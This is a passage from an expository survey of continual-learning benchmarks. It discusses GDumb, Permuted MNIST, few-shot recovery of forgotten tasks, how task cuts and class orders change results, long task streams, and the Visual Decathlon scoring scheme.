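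Hsu and colleagues do not conclude that the task-incremental version is solved. They recommend testing on harder datasets and longer streams, where the regularisation methods kept getting worse as tasks accumulated.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) proposed an extremely simple baseline called GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner". It stores images as they arrive until its memory is full. After that, it stores a new image only if the image's class has less than an equal share of the memory, and it makes room by deleting a random image from the largest class. It trains only when a test comes, starting a new network from scratch on the stored images alone. For a task-incremental test, it masks the outputs that do not belong to the task.

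| Final accuracy (%) | Stored images | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, class-incremental, one pass | 500 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| Split CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, class-incremental, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 |

GDumb's result on CIFAR-10 is the strongest evidence against the competing methods. It trained on only 2% of the images, yet it beat methods that trained on the entire stream and had a memory of the same size. Those methods lost more to forgetting or to poor use of their memory than they gained from the other 98% of the images. GDumb trained in 60 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. On a faster card, elastic weight consolidation took 250 seconds, and the memory-based method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took more than 5,000.

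Part of GDumb's lead comes from the rules of the comparison. In the one-pass condition, other methods may use each new image for only one update, while GDumb trains on its memory until accuracy stops improving. When the other methods may also make many passes over each task, as in the last row, GDumb falls far behind. Its accuracy over the whole stream averaged 45.2%, against 63.8% for BiC, the best method. But GDumb beat BiC by 58.4% to 47.1% on another version of CIFAR-100, which starts with 50 classes and then adds one at a time.

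GDumb also shows that a network can do well on MNIST with a small part of the data. With 4,400 stored images, about 7% of the training set, it reached 97.8% in the class-incremental condition, slightly above the score of Hsu and colleagues' network trained on all 60,000. A high score for replay on Split MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would do on data where a small sample is not enough.

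*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb is not a valid continual-learning strategy because it never adapts a model and has to retrain from scratch for each new task. That is true, and Prabhu, Torr and Dokania do not claim to have solved continual learning. But GDumb is still useful as a baseline. If a method with the same memory scores lower, its training on the stream has produced a worse model than training from scratch on the stored examples alone.

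### What Permuted MNIST can and cannot test

Regularisation methods had also looked good on Permuted MNIST, which has a shared head and needs no task identity. But it fails the first of Farquhar and Gal's requirements, that new inputs should resemble old ones. They point out that the rover's terrain may change, but its sensors are not rewired at random.

They explain the effect through the derivative given above, which is largest when the network is confident and wrong. A network trained on the digits 0 to 4 tends to misclassify a 7 as one of those digits with near certainty. The resulting gradients are large and outweigh the penalty that protects the old weights. Permuted images don't resemble the ones the network was trained on, so its predictions are less certain, the gradients are smaller, and the penalty has more influence from the start.

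To test this, Farquhar and Gal trained VCL on one task and then for 15 small batches on a second, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. The entropy was 0.003 when the second task was the digits 5 to 9 and 0.453 when it was a permutation. As they had predicted, the gradients from new images in the output layer were much smaller after the permutation. An even spread over ten classes would give an entropy of about 2.3 in natural units, so the network's predictions were less certain after a permutation but still far from uniform. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show that it is complete.

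Other results also suggest that the benchmark is easy. Hsu and colleagues found that their baselines generally did as well or better on permuted tasks than on split ones, although the permuted stream had more tasks and more classes. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) argues that Permuted MNIST mainly tests the size of the network. The first task already teaches the network to tell ten digits apart, and a large network has plenty of spare units for each new arrangement of pixels. The paper cites a score of 98.4% after ten tasks with layers of 2,000 units. For a fairer comparison, it recommends two hidden layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks. Farquhar repeated his criticism in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022).

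Permuted MNIST is too artificial to predict real use well, but its artificiality can be helpful in the laboratory. An experimenter can produce any number of equally difficult tasks that have almost nothing in common. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shuffles the labels as well as the pixels, so that even the last layer has little to carry over. It also repeats the first permutation as every second task, while the others appear only once. This cleanly tests how much effort a learner should put into remembering something that will recur. The same test would be hard to run with natural photographs, because a new task always shares something with the old ones.

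*Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* makes the benchmark harder by limiting replay to a few examples from a few past tasks. As the memory covered fewer old tasks, accuracy fell and forgetting became visible again.

The criticism and the defence of Permuted MNIST are compatible, because they concern different uses. The benchmark can show how a network behaves when tasks are unrelated. When it is used to compare methods, however, it favours those that rely on a penalty, and better performance on it does not predict better performance on Split MNIST with one head.

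### How much forgotten knowledge comes back after a few examples

Farquhar and Gal's masked test had already suggested that a network can score near 20% and still hold most of what it learned. In June 2026, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues examined this directly in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*. They trained networks on five streams, saved a copy after every task, and tested each copy on all tasks, past and future. Before each test, the copy took ten training steps on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples ("shots") of that task. Zero shots is the standard test.

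The streams were Split MNIST in its usual pairs of digits; Split CIFAR-100 with classes assigned at random to 10 or 20 tasks; Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks that follow the dataset's own groups of related classes; and Rotated MNIST in 20 steps of 20°, with up to 5° of random variation. The comparison covered two replay methods, elastic weight consolidation, two other methods, and ordinary training, which has no protection against forgetting.

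As usual, with zero shots the replay methods kept nearly all of their earlier accuracy, and ordinary training often fell close to the accuracy of random guessing. With five shots, performance recovered to nearly its earlier best in every setting, and ordinary training came close to the replay methods. On some streams, one or two examples per class greatly improved performance.

A network might learn a small task from five examples whether or not it had seen the task before, so Inamdar and colleagues compared old tasks with tasks the network had not yet seen. The same few examples helped much more on the old tasks, which is evidence that the network had kept something from them. The researchers compare this to the relearning effect in people, who pick up forgotten material faster than new material. For every method but one, the average score on old tasks after ten shots also stayed roughly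 level across the 20-task streams, so what remained of earlier tasks did not fade as the stream went on.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result. In one experiment, accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero by the end of the stream. Training only a new linear output layer on the frozen network restored it to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original score. That test used the first task's training data rather than a handful of examples, so it shows what the features could still support but is weaker evidence of how quickly a network recovers.

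*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) measured the same gap under replay. A small memory kept the classes separable in the network's features, but the output head needed a much larger memory to keep classifying them correctly. The gap closed fully only when the memory held almost all the old data. It was wide with a single shared head and much smaller with one head per task.

Srivastava and colleagues' experiment showed that restoring an old head is not enough to undo the damage, because the layers below it have shifted. If the old classes are still distinct after the shift, a few new examples can refit the network. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) proposes that forgetting involves a quick loss of access to everything old at once and a slower erosion of each item. A single forgetting score adds the two together.

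The recovery results on simple images need some caution. RanDumb reached 98.3% on MNIST with untrained features, so a good score from a retrained output layer does not prove that learned features survived. The 2026 study's comparison with future tasks is a better safeguard, but it works less well on Rotated MNIST, where the images rotate through a full circle over the stream and the last two tasks look much like the first two.

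Older papers that said a network had "lost" or "erased" an earlier task in a task- or domain-incremental test went beyond their evidence, because the scores showed only that the network could not do the task at that moment. The reported advantage of replay over ordinary training should also be read more narrowly. Replay kept old tasks ready for use, but ordinary training retained much of the same knowledge in a form that a few examples could restore.

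The class-incremental failures reported by Farquhar and Gal and by Hsu and colleagues still stand, because none of the five streams in the 2026 study required the network to choose among the classes of all tasks. Each adapted copy was also tested only on the task it had just practised, so the study does not show that one network could recover all its old tasks together, or that refreshing one would leave the others intact. A few-shot test also assumes that someone still has examples of the old task. The hospital that had to delete its patient records would have none, so the zero-shot score remains the relevant one there.

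## Does it matter how the dataset is cut into tasks?

Researchers who use Split CIFAR-100 train on the same images, but they choose how many classes go into each task, which classes go together and in what order the tasks arrive. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 continual-learning benchmarks in October 2026 and found versions of Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task. A random guess among a task's classes is therefore correct between 2% and 50% of the time, depending on the version.

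The number of classes also limits the length of the stream. MNIST has only enough for five tasks of two classes each. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) therefore studies long-term forgetting on CIFAR-100 and on EMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten characters. Splitting CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks leaves one class in each, so a task-incremental test measures nothing because the learner has only one answer to choose from.

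### Which classes share a task

CIFAR-100 also has coarser labels that group its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The trees, for example, are maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. If a researcher splits the dataset at random into ten tasks of ten classes, each of the other four trees has a 1 in 11 chance of being in the same task as maple, so on average 3.6 of the four land in other tasks. The network then rarely has to tell a maple from an oak in the task-incremental condition, because the two usually belong to different output heads. In the class-incremental condition, it does have to tell them apart, usually without having trained on both together.

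Some researchers deliberately use the superclasses to define tasks, but in opposite ways. Besides an ordinary stream of 20 tasks, Chen and colleagues used one with five tasks of 20 classes, one from every superclass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation*, instead put similar classes together. They trained a network with the learning without forgetting method on ten tasks of ten classes, ordering the classes alphabetically (so the first task ran from apple to bottle), in the fixed random order from iCaRL, or by superclass. The network forgot markedly more with the superclass order than with the other two, although the images and the method were the same.

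Two papers can therefore both report results on ten-task Split CIFAR-100 even though they ran different tests. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warned against comparing methods across different class subsets and random class orders.

### What three random orders can miss

Researchers who average over several class orders usually run three, according to Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, often with the random seeds 0, 42 and 1993. With $N$ classes in $K$ tasks of $M$ classes each, the number of possible sequences is

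$$\frac{N!}{(M!)^K}$$

which is about $10^{92}$ for ten tasks of ten. That figure is less alarming than it looks. The error of an average depends on how many sequences one samples and how widely the scores vary, and hardly at all on how many sequences exist. But three samples can easily miss how wide the variation is.

To measure the variation, Lai and colleagues split six CIFAR-100 classes into three tasks of two and ran all 90 possible sequences. The final accuracy of elastic weight consolidation ranged from 12.5% to 39.0%. The three usual seeds all gave results between 26.2% and 27.5%, so a paper that relied on them would have reported that class order hardly affects the method. The seeds also gave a misleading worst-case comparison with DER, a method that enlarges the network for each new task. Elastic weight consolidation had a higher minimum accuracy than DER over the three seeds (26.2%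 against 24.2%), but a lower one over all 90 sequences (12.5% against 16.8%).

Using only six classes probably exaggerates the effect, because lucky and unlucky groups partly cancel out when there are 100. The 90 sequences also differ in both grouping and order, since six classes can be split into three pairs in 15 ways and each set of pairs can arrive in six orders. *A continual learning survey* (2019) kept the tasks fixed and changed only their order, for example from hard to easy or from easy to hard. It found little difference on either of its two datasets. The grouping may therefore matter more than the order, but the two studies' datasets and methods differ too much to be sure.

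Lai and colleagues recommend replacing the three random sequences with one predicted to be easy, one predicted to be hard and one chosen at random. They predict difficulty from how similar the class names are. In the six-class test, this method found the exact worst score for elastic weight consolidation, but the best score it found was 28.2%, far below the actual best of 39.0%. Where training takes little compute, it is simpler to run many more orders. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) averages over 200 orders.

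### More tasks from the same classes

*CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026) cuts CIFAR-100 into 20, 50 and 100 tasks and gives every method a memory of 2,500 images and the same amount of training computation. The methods receive no labels and no signal when a task ends. Each is scored by linear evaluation, in which the experimenter freezes the network's features and trains a linear classifier on top. This table gives the accuracy on all classes seen so far, measured at the end of each task and averaged, for the new method and two rivals that also store images.

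| Average accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 (%) | 20 tasks of 5 classes | 50 tasks of 2 | 100 tasks of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIMB | 41.3 | 38.7 | 38.6 |
| CLA-R | 39.9 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| MinRed | 39.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 |

On CIFAR-100, CLIMB has a statistically significant lead with 20 tasks but no lead with 50. Lefebvre and colleagues chose its settings on the 20-task version, which may have helped it there. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, CLIMB's lead in final accuracy over the next-best method instead grew from 1.9 points with 20 tasks to 3.6 with 50. When the number of classes per task varied at random between 1 and 12, the best methods on CIFAR-100 again performed about equally well.

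### Streams of hundreds of tasks

Dziadzio and colleagues avoid the limit on the number of classes by generating new ones. Their program, Infinite dSprites, draws random closed shapes and renders each one at five sizes, five angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, which gives 625 images per shape. Their main test has 500 tasks of ten new shapes each, in the class-incremental condition.

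Elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting deteriorated rapidly after ten tasks. Replay with a memory of 20,000 images held up longer, but its accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks, a decline that a ten-task benchmark would not have shown. Because the memory has a fixed size, it holds only about four images of each of the 5,000 shapes by the end. Dziadzio and colleagues also ran Learning to Prompt, which keeps a large pretrained model frozen and trains a small set of extra inputs for it. Its accuracy declined quickly over 100 tasks, but it had scored below 60% on the first one, so part of its failure comes from the unfamiliar images rather than the length of the stream.

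The number of classes grows with the number of tasks here, so scores might fall only because thousands of shapes are hard to tell apart. The paper's own method is evidence against that. It stores one standard picture of each shape and trains a network to work out how an image has been moved, turned and resized. It then undoes those changes and picks the closest stored picture. After 200 tasks, the researchers added 1,000 new shapes to the 2,000 in memory, and the method identified the new ones with 93% accuracy. However, training requires the exact transformation of every image and a clean picture of every shape, which photographs don't come with. Dziadzio and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

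Long streams of photographs have since become more common. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) rejects CIFAR-100 as too small and uses the larger OmniBenchmark-1K collection. On 100 tasks from the same collection, *CLARE* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 66.9%, more than twice that of SD-LoRA, an earlier method. The methods in both papers start from pretrained models, so their results can't be compared directly with those of networks that learned the generated shapes from scratch.

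### Separating the stream, the cut and the learner

Putting fewer classes into each task changes both when the images arrive and when the experimenter scores the network. Korte and colleagues argue that researchers should distinguish the stream, the task cut and the learner. The stream is the data in the order they arrive. The task cut is the set of boundaries drawn across the stream. The learner is the network, together with its rule for updating weights and any old data it can still use.

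"Similarity" can refer to three different things. Two moments in a stream can be similar. Two tasks can also be similar, but that depends on the boundaries, since a longer task covers more varied data and so overlaps more with its neighbours. Finally, a particular network can represent two tasks in similar ways. A claim about similarity and forgetting is hard to check without knowing which kind of similarity is involved.

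Korte and colleagues built a stream of tasks that they could control completely. A small network, the teacher, turns ten input numbers into two outputs, and its weights move along a smooth path so that its outputs slowly drift. A larger network, the student, learns to reproduce those outputs. The researchers sample the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the path, and each point gives one task. The student always receives 10,000 training examples in total, so each task has 2,000 examples when there are 5 tasks and 200 when there are 50. After the last task, the researchers measure the student's error on every task.

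With the finest cut, the student's retention varied more across tasks. Its error was higher than with the coarser cuts on tasks where the teacher differed most from its final state, and lower on tasks where the teacher resembled that state, even much earlier ones. With 50 tasks in reverse order, the pattern of errors along the path also reversed. With the tasks shuffled, a task's position on the path no longer predicted how well the student retained it.

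The experiment has two weaknesses. Korte and colleagues report only the error at the end of the stream, so we can't tell what the student forgot from what it never learned well, and it may learn less from a task with 200 examples than from one with 2,000. The three versions also contain different data. The teacher doesn't change during a task, so a student with 5 tasks never sees the roughly 45 intermediate states that a student with 50 tasks trains on. The experiment therefore varies how finely it samples the stream as well as where the boundaries fall.

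### One record of network traffic in three cuts

Filat and colleagues come closer to changing only the task boundaries. They used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider, for the 100 addresses with the densest records. A transformer reads two days of traffic and predicts the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes. The researchers cut the record into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which makes roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks, and kept the model and the order of the data the same.

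They compared ordinary training, which they call fine-tuning, with replay, elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting. The scores are squared errors multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. They measured forgetting with the maximum-based formula, reversed for errors, so a negative value means the error fell further.

| | Error, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | 30 days | 44 days |
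|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

A researcher who used only 30-day tasks would conclude that plain fine-tuning hardly forgets and that the other methods have nothing to fix. With 44-day tasks, plain fine-tuning forgets a good deal, and the two regularisation methods are clearly better. Elastic weight consolidation has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks.

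Task boundaries affect training even in plain fine-tuning, which doesn't use them to protect old knowledge. The network makes repeated passes over each task until its error on held-out data stops improving, then moves on to the next. The length of a task therefore determines how much data the network can revisit together.

Errors from different cuts are not quite in the same units, because Filat and colleagues divide the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data. Each cut also has its own test sets, so comparing methods within a column is safer than comparing columns. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the small gaps in the 9-day and 30-day columns mean little. The main limitation is that this is one forecasting dataset, cut by time and not by class. It shows that moving the boundaries can change a conclusion, but not how often that happens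 with images.

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training anything. They describe each cut by two sets of distances, one between the data of neighbouring tasks and one between the data of tasks further apart. The difference between two cuts $\tau$ and $\sigma$ is then

$$D(\tau,\sigma) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{near}}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{far}}^2}$$

where $D_{\text{near}}$ and $D_{\text{far}}$ measure how much each set of distances differs between the two cuts. They shift every boundary at random by up to a day and average $D$ between the original cut and the shifted ones. A high average means that the tasks depend heavily on exactly where the boundaries fall. The result was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. By this measure the 44-day cut is the most robust, yet it is the one with the largest errors and the results that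 stand apart from the other two. The check may reveal fragile boundaries, but in this case it gave no warning of the cut that changed the conclusion.

### When a random cut removes the difference between tasks

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) found that the cut had an even larger effect on a comparison of methods. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in three parts, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Jhajj and Lin trained a model to fill in missing parts of facts, using a graph with 272,115 training facts and 237 kinds of relation. They cut the facts into four tasks in two ways. In the relation-based cut, each task had its own set of about 59 relations, with common and rare ones spread evenly across the tasks. In the random cut, they shuffled all the facts and divided them into four equal parts, so most relations appeared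 in several tasks.

| Forgetting (%) | Plain training | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-based cut | 12.62 | 6.85 |
| Random cut | 2.81 | 5.08 |

Elastic weight consolidation nearly halved forgetting with the relation-based cut but almost doubled it with the random cut. Jhajj and Lin emphasise that the method narrows the gap between the two cuts from 9.8 points to 1.8, and take this as a sign that it generalises across ways of building tasks. But the gap narrowed partly because the method increased forgetting on the random cut. When every task is a representative sample of the whole dataset, later training continues to cover the old material, and a penalty on changing the weights may only interfere with learning.

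"Random" means something different here than in Split CIFAR-100. A random split of CIFAR-100 shuffles whole classes, so every task still introduces new classes. Jhajj and Lin shuffled individual facts, which removes most of the difference between tasks. They tested only one model on one graph, with four tasks. However, they repeated each run with five random seeds, and the gaps in the table are much larger than the variation between runs.

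### What a paper should report about its cut

In their review, Korte and colleagues found that every benchmark fixes whether the learner receives task identity and whether it gets a signal at task boundaries, though papers don't always state this. Most benchmarks also describe how their tasks came about. Few give any measure of how similar the tasks are, and only one, a robotics benchmark called LIBERO, states the breadth of its tasks by listing what varies within them. Researchers use the word "task" both for telling two handwritten digits apart and for a whole dataset of instructions for a language model. No standard measure of breadth exists, so a paper cannot be expected to report one. It can report the following:

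- the classes in each task, or the code and random seed that produce them, and whether the grouping follows chance, the alphabet or superclasses
- the number of orders it averages over, with the lowest score as well as the mean
- what the learner does at a boundary, such as saving old weights, switching heads or changing what it keeps in memory
- how many passes the learner makes over one task before the next begins
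- which cut the researchers used to tune each method's settings
- results for at least one other cut, together with the accuracy over all test examples, which doesn't change when someone merely regroups the same predictions into other tasks

Most of this takes a few lines of text, but the second cut requires another full set of training runs. That takes little compute on Split MNIST and a lot on a stream of several hundred tasks.

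## What does a decathlon-style collection of datasets show?

However researchers split CIFAR-100, every task consists of small colour photographs from the same collection. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) asked whether one network can recognise things as different as dog breeds and street numbers. They combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark called the Visual Decathlon, where models earn points on each dataset and are ranked by their total, as in the athletic event. A later benchmark, decaNLP, applied the idea to ten language tasks.

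| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Images for training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| SVHN | House numbers | 10 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday things and animals | 100 | 50,000 |
| German Traffic Signs | Cropped road signs | 43 | 40,000 |
| Daimler Pedestrians | Grey street scenes with or without a pedestrian | 2 | 30,000 |
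| Omniglot | Handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | 1,623 | 26,000 |
| UCF101 | Human actions in YouTube videos | 101 | 9,000 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | 7,000 |
| Describable Textures | Surfaces such as "bubbly" or "cracked" | 47 | 4,000 |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 102 | 2,000 |

ImageNet has about 650 times as many images as Flowers102. Omniglot has the most classes but only about 16 images for each. To save computation, Rebuffi and colleagues resized every image so its shorter side has 72 pixels, which shrinks the ImageNet photographs considerably and enlarges the 18-by-36-pixel pedestrian images. They also turned each video into a single image that summarises the movement. Entrants may train only on the supplied data. At test time the model receives the name of the dataset with each image, as in task-incremental learning.

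### How the points work

The score adds up ten terms, one for each dataset $d$:

$$S = \sum_{d=1}^{10} 1000\left(\frac{\max(0,\;E_d^{\max} - E_d)}{E_d^{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $E_d$ is the model's test error and $E_d^{\max}$ is the error at or above which a model earns no points. A perfect model earns 1,000 points per dataset and 10,000 in total. Rebuffi and colleagues set $E_d^{\max}$ to twice the error of a strong baseline, which trains a network on ImageNet and then fine-tunes a separate copy of it on each other dataset. The baseline's error is therefore half of $E_d^{\max}$ on every dataset. Squaring that half gives a quarter of the points, or 250 per dataset and 2,500 in total.

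The exponent of 2 makes later improvements worth more. On CIFAR-100 the baseline's error is 17.9%, and a model starts earning points when its error falls below twice that, 35.8%. Cutting the error from 35.8% to 17.9% earns 250 points, and halving it again earns another 312, although the second cut removes only half as many errors.

The number of points earned for a given gain in accuracy also depends on the dataset. A model scores points only when its error is below 4.9% on traffic signs or 80.3% on ImageNet. Raising accuracy on traffic signs from 98.31% to 98.57% adds about 72 points, while the same gain on ImageNet, starting from 61.44%, adds about 3.

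The decathlon score can change a lot when mean accuracy hardly moves. In *Universal Representations*, Li, Liu and Bilen (2022) trained separate networks on groups of datasets, then trained a single network to reproduce the features of all those networks. Across three random groupings, mean accuracy stayed between 79.26% and 79.44%, but the scores were 3,513, 3,570 and 3,759. A 200-point lead over another method may therefore mean little.

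### A higher mean and a lower score

Rebuffi and colleagues compared ten networks trained from scratch, one per dataset, with a design that keeps the ImageNet network frozen except in its batch-normalisation layers. For each new dataset, this design learns only a new scale and shift for the signals in those layers, which hold less than 0.1% of the network's weights.

| | Ten networks from scratch | Frozen network with batch-norm adapters |
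|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70.32% | 71.76% |
| Decathlon score | 1,625 | 1,363 |
| Points on SVHN | 261 | 21 |
| Points on Omniglot | 294 | 147 |
| Points on Aircraft | 211 | 80 |
| Points on Textures | 90 | 208 |
| Points on Flowers | 0 | 93 |

Mean accuracy weights a percentage point equally on every dataset, whereas the decathlon score weights it relative to the baseline's error. On SVHN, the network trained from scratch reached 96.6% and the adapted one about 94.1% (calculated from its decathlon points). The adapted network scored 240 fewer decathlon points because of that 2.5-point gap in accuracy. On Flowers, it was ahead by about 18 percentage points, 74% against 56%, but scored only 93 more decathlon points.

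Li and colleagues also report a third measure, the average percentage change in accuracy relative to the fine-tuned baseline. Piggyback, a method that learns which weights of a frozen network to switch off for each dataset, has an average change of exactly zero, although its decathlon score is 338 points higher than the baseline's.

The smallest datasets can strongly affect the total score. Rebuffi and colleagues' method adds small trainable layers, called residual adapters, to the frozen network. With one setting for weight decay (a penalty on large weights) across all datasets, it scored 2,118. When they chose the setting separately for each dataset, it scored 2,621, and about half of the gain came from the dataset of 2,000 flower images.

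### Learning many datasets without a set order

The decathlon does not prescribe a sequence. Rebuffi and colleagues present sequential learning only as a convenient way to train on many datasets. In their main experiments, the network learns ImageNet and then each of the other nine datasets separately, so it never learns one of the nine after another. They also trained all the weights on the ten datasets together, taking one batch from each in turn, which raised the score from 2,621 to 2,643. Entrants may use ten separate networks, as the baseline does, so the results table lists each model's size next to its score.

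The benchmark measures how well a model performs on ten datasets at the end of training, regardless of their order. It gives no scores over time, so forgetting and backward transfer are undefined.

Decathlon results can still show whether a network has enough capacity for all the datasets. Li and colleagues' shared network scored 3,560 with the same number of feature weights as one ordinary network, and 4,005 with adapters that doubled its size, both well above the 2,500 scored by the ten fine-tuned networks. But the shared network saw all ten datasets throughout training, so these scores don't show that it could have learned them one after another.

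Rebuffi and colleagues tested forgetting separately, using pairs of datasets. They started with a network that classified 59.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, fine-tuned all its weights on one of the other nine datasets, and tested it on ImageNet again. They repeated this with the method Learning without Forgetting at two learning rates.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) after training on | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without forgetting, high rate | Learning without forgetting, low rate |
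|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.1 | 4.1 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6 | 21.0 | 33.0 |
| Pedestrians | 0.6 | 23.8 | 53.3 |
| Textures | 0.7 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Traffic signs | 1.4 | 11.5 | 23.7 |
| Flowers | 27.2 | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| Omniglot | 13.4 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| SVHN | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.3 |
| UCF101 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 29.0 |

Plain fine-tuning wiped out most of the ImageNet accuracy in every case. Fine-tuning on Flowers did the least damage. Flowers is the smallest dataset, so the network probably made the fewest weight updates on it. But fine-tuning on Textures, which is nearly as small, left an ImageNet accuracy of only 0.7%, so dataset size alone can't explain the differences.

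The learning rate matters about as much as the choice of dataset. With the low rate, Learning without Forgetting kept 38.0% accuracy on ImageNet after training on Aircraft, instead of 4.1%, but accuracy on Aircraft dropped from 61.1% to 50.6%. Residual adapters kept 59.2% on ImageNet in all nine cases because the ImageNet weights stay frozen.

This test has two tasks, and ImageNet always comes first. It measures how much learning each smaller dataset reduces performance on ImageNet, but not how the smaller datasets affect one another or how forgetting builds up over a long stream of tasks.

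### Why task identity is easy to guess

Most entries in the decathlon need to be given the dataset's name at test time. To see what happens without it, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a small extra network to guess which dataset an image comes from, and it was right 99.8% of the time.

A model that first guesses the dataset and then uses the corresponding adapters and output head is right with probability

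$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right dataset}) \times P(\text{right class} \mid \text{right dataset})$$

The 0.2% of wrong guesses therefore lower the overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The decathlon score fell from 2,643 to 2,503. The points imply that accuracy fell by about two percentage points on Textures, one on Flowers and a quarter of a point on traffic signs. The small datasets probably lost more accuracy than the 99.8% of correct guesses suggests, because they supply few of the test images.

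*Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (Rosenfeld and Tsotsos, 2017) did the same with eight datasets, including plankton photographs and human sketches, and its "dataset decider" reached 99% accuracy. Both of these networks for guessing the dataset trained on images from all the datasets at once, which a continual learner can't do.

*Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) removed this shortcut. It trained a separate model for each dataset, along with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on birds reconstructs birds well and cars badly. At test time, each autoencoder reconstructs the image's features, and the method uses the model paired with the autoencoder that has the smallest error. Training an autoencoder requires no data from the other datasets.

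With datasets of indoor scenes, birds and flowers, the gate chose the right model for 99.2% of test images. After cars, aircraft and human actions were added, it was right for 97.6% on average, against 97.8% for a classifier trained on all six datasets together. The whole system classified 67.3% of images correctly, slightly more than a single network trained jointly (66.5%). Without the gate, choosing the most confident of the six models gave only 48.7%. The gate's mistakes included pictures of rooms with people in them, which could belong to either scenes or actions.

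In a split benchmark, identifying which task an image comes from can be as hard as telling a maple from an oak. Images from different datasets often differ in colour, sharpness or background, so a network may identify a house number as coming from SVHN without recognising the digit.

Regularisation methods failed on Split MNIST without task identity, but withholding it can make little difference when every dataset looks distinct. A good score without task identity on a collection of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can separate old and new classes that resemble each other.

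The method must also use the differences between the datasets' images, because a single shared head still favours the newest classes no matter how distinct the images are.

### Sequences of eight datasets

Other researchers turned collections like the decathlon's into continual-learning streams. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) uses eight datasets in a fixed order: flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and SVHN. The first three have only 2,040, 5,360 and 5,994 samples. The network is pretrained on ImageNet, has a separate output head for each dataset, and receives the task identity at test time. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) repeats this order and crops the car, aircraft and action images to the relevant part, since an image may contain more than one object.

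The paper's own regularisation method rates each weight's importance by how strongly it affects the network's output, so it can measure importance on unlabelled images. After all eight datasets, its average forgetting was 0.49%, while plain fine-tuning led to severe forgetting. The method's mean accuracy was 2% above that of synaptic intelligence.

Forgetting was milder in a preliminary test with pairs of the small datasets. Plain fine-tuning on the second dataset lowered accuracy on the first by 8 to 13 points, and the new method reduced the loss to between 0.4 and 1.4 points. In Rebuffi and colleagues' pairwise test, fine-tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy by 33 to 60 points. The difference is probably due in part to starting from ImageNet weights, which already suited the small datasets fairly well and so didn't need to change much for either one. The two experiments also used different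 networks and training settings.

*Memory Aware Synapses* also shows that protecting less leaves more room to learn. In one run, the experimenters computed importance only from images of one flower species. At the end of the stream, forgetting was 2% on that species and 8% on the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last dataset, SVHN, was 84% instead of 69%.

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, used another eight datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, traffic signs and faces of 100 famous people. They objected that splitting one dataset unrealistically assumes all data come from the same distribution. They trained their network from random weights and repeated every experiment with ten random orders of the datasets.

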